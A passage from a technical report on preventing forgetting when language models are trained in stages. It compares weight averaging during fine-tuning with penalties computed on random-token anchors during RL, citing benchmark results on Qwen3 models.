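Other methods try to prevent forgetting during a new stage. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, tested one of the simplest, Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging. The developer saves the weights at the start of a stage. At regular intervals and at the end, the developer replaces the current weights with a weighted average of the current and saved weights. After each interval, training continues from the average. With a weight of one half, each averaging step halves the model's distance from the saved weights.

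Continuing to train after each average seems to help. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics and then law, averaging during training preserved as much mathematics as averaging once at the end, and law accuracy was about 2 points higher. Lookahead, a related method in which the saved copy moves along with the model, gave similar results to averaging during training.

The averaging weight controls how much of its earlier training the model keeps. On the same model, increasing the overall weight on the old checkpoint from 0.25 to 0.75 raised mathematics from 69.9 to 73.0 and lowered law from 91.2 to 88.1, a loss of about one point in law for each point gained in mathematics. The mathematics refresh had a better tradeoff, restoring 8 points while lowering writing by half a point, but averaging needs no old data.

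Averaging requires one stored copy of the weights being trained and a little arithmetic. In a sequence of four text-classification tasks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for replaying old examples, and took 18.5% less training time in the one stage that was timed. These runs trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, so the stored copy was small too.

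The advantage of averaging depends on model size. With adapters on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaging finished 2.7 points behind a more elaborate method that combines replay with adaptive merging, but at 14 billion parameters it was 1.0 point ahead. Ordinary fine-tuning at a lower learning rate also came close to averaging on the mathematics-to-law task. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on tasks with checkable answers, so they do not show how averaging would affect a writing skill or how it would work under RL.

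### Anchors made of random tokens

Developers can also prevent damage by penalizing the new model for drifting from the old one, as measured on a set of inputs called anchors. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that sequences of random tokens can work as well as or better than anchors that represent the skills developers want to keep, though developers usually assume that anchors must represent those skills.

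Before RL begins, the developer runs the starting model on 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens and records its predictions at each position. Each training step includes a few of these sequences, and the model is penalized if its predictions on them have changed. The penalty treats tokens with similar meanings as close, so replacing a word with a near-synonym adds little to the penalty. It gives the most weight to positions where the starting model's predictions were split among a few likely tokens.

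Random text works as anchors because anchors only have to reveal changes in the weights. A model still makes specific predictions for nonsense, and weight changes that damage a skill tend to disturb those predictions too. Real examples reveal damage to the skills they cover but can completely miss damage to others. In one comparison, real anchors preserved the ability to read text in images, which their source data included, but not the ability to understand diagrams, which the data did not include.

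Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images as well as text. They trained models of three sizes on each of three domains separately, and in each of these nine cases measured the largest relative loss on any of ten other benchmarks. With random anchors, that loss ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. Every other method they ran on all nine cases lost at least 36% on a benchmark in at least one case. Plain GRPO lost as much as 67%, on a test of counting objects, while gains on other tests kept the overall average nearly unchanged.

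The penalty adds about 11% to the time for each training step, compared with 37% for a common penalty computed on the training prompts. Random anchors did worse than real examples with 320 sequences but matched them with 640. Most of the results come from single runs, although three repeats of one setting led to the same conclusions.

The benefit for the text-only sequences in this report would probably be smaller. RL caused far less forgetting in four text-only models than in the image-reading ones, and the anchors reduced it further. The experiments also covered only one new domain at a time. For a longer sequence, a developer could record the predictions again before each stage so that they reflect the skills learned in earlier stages, but the paper does not test this. Its theory also implies that random anchors cannot fully protect a skill that closely resembles the new task, because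 the two depend on the same directions in the weights. The loss of mathematics to question answering may be such a case, and a refresh with real mathematics problems would then still be necessary.
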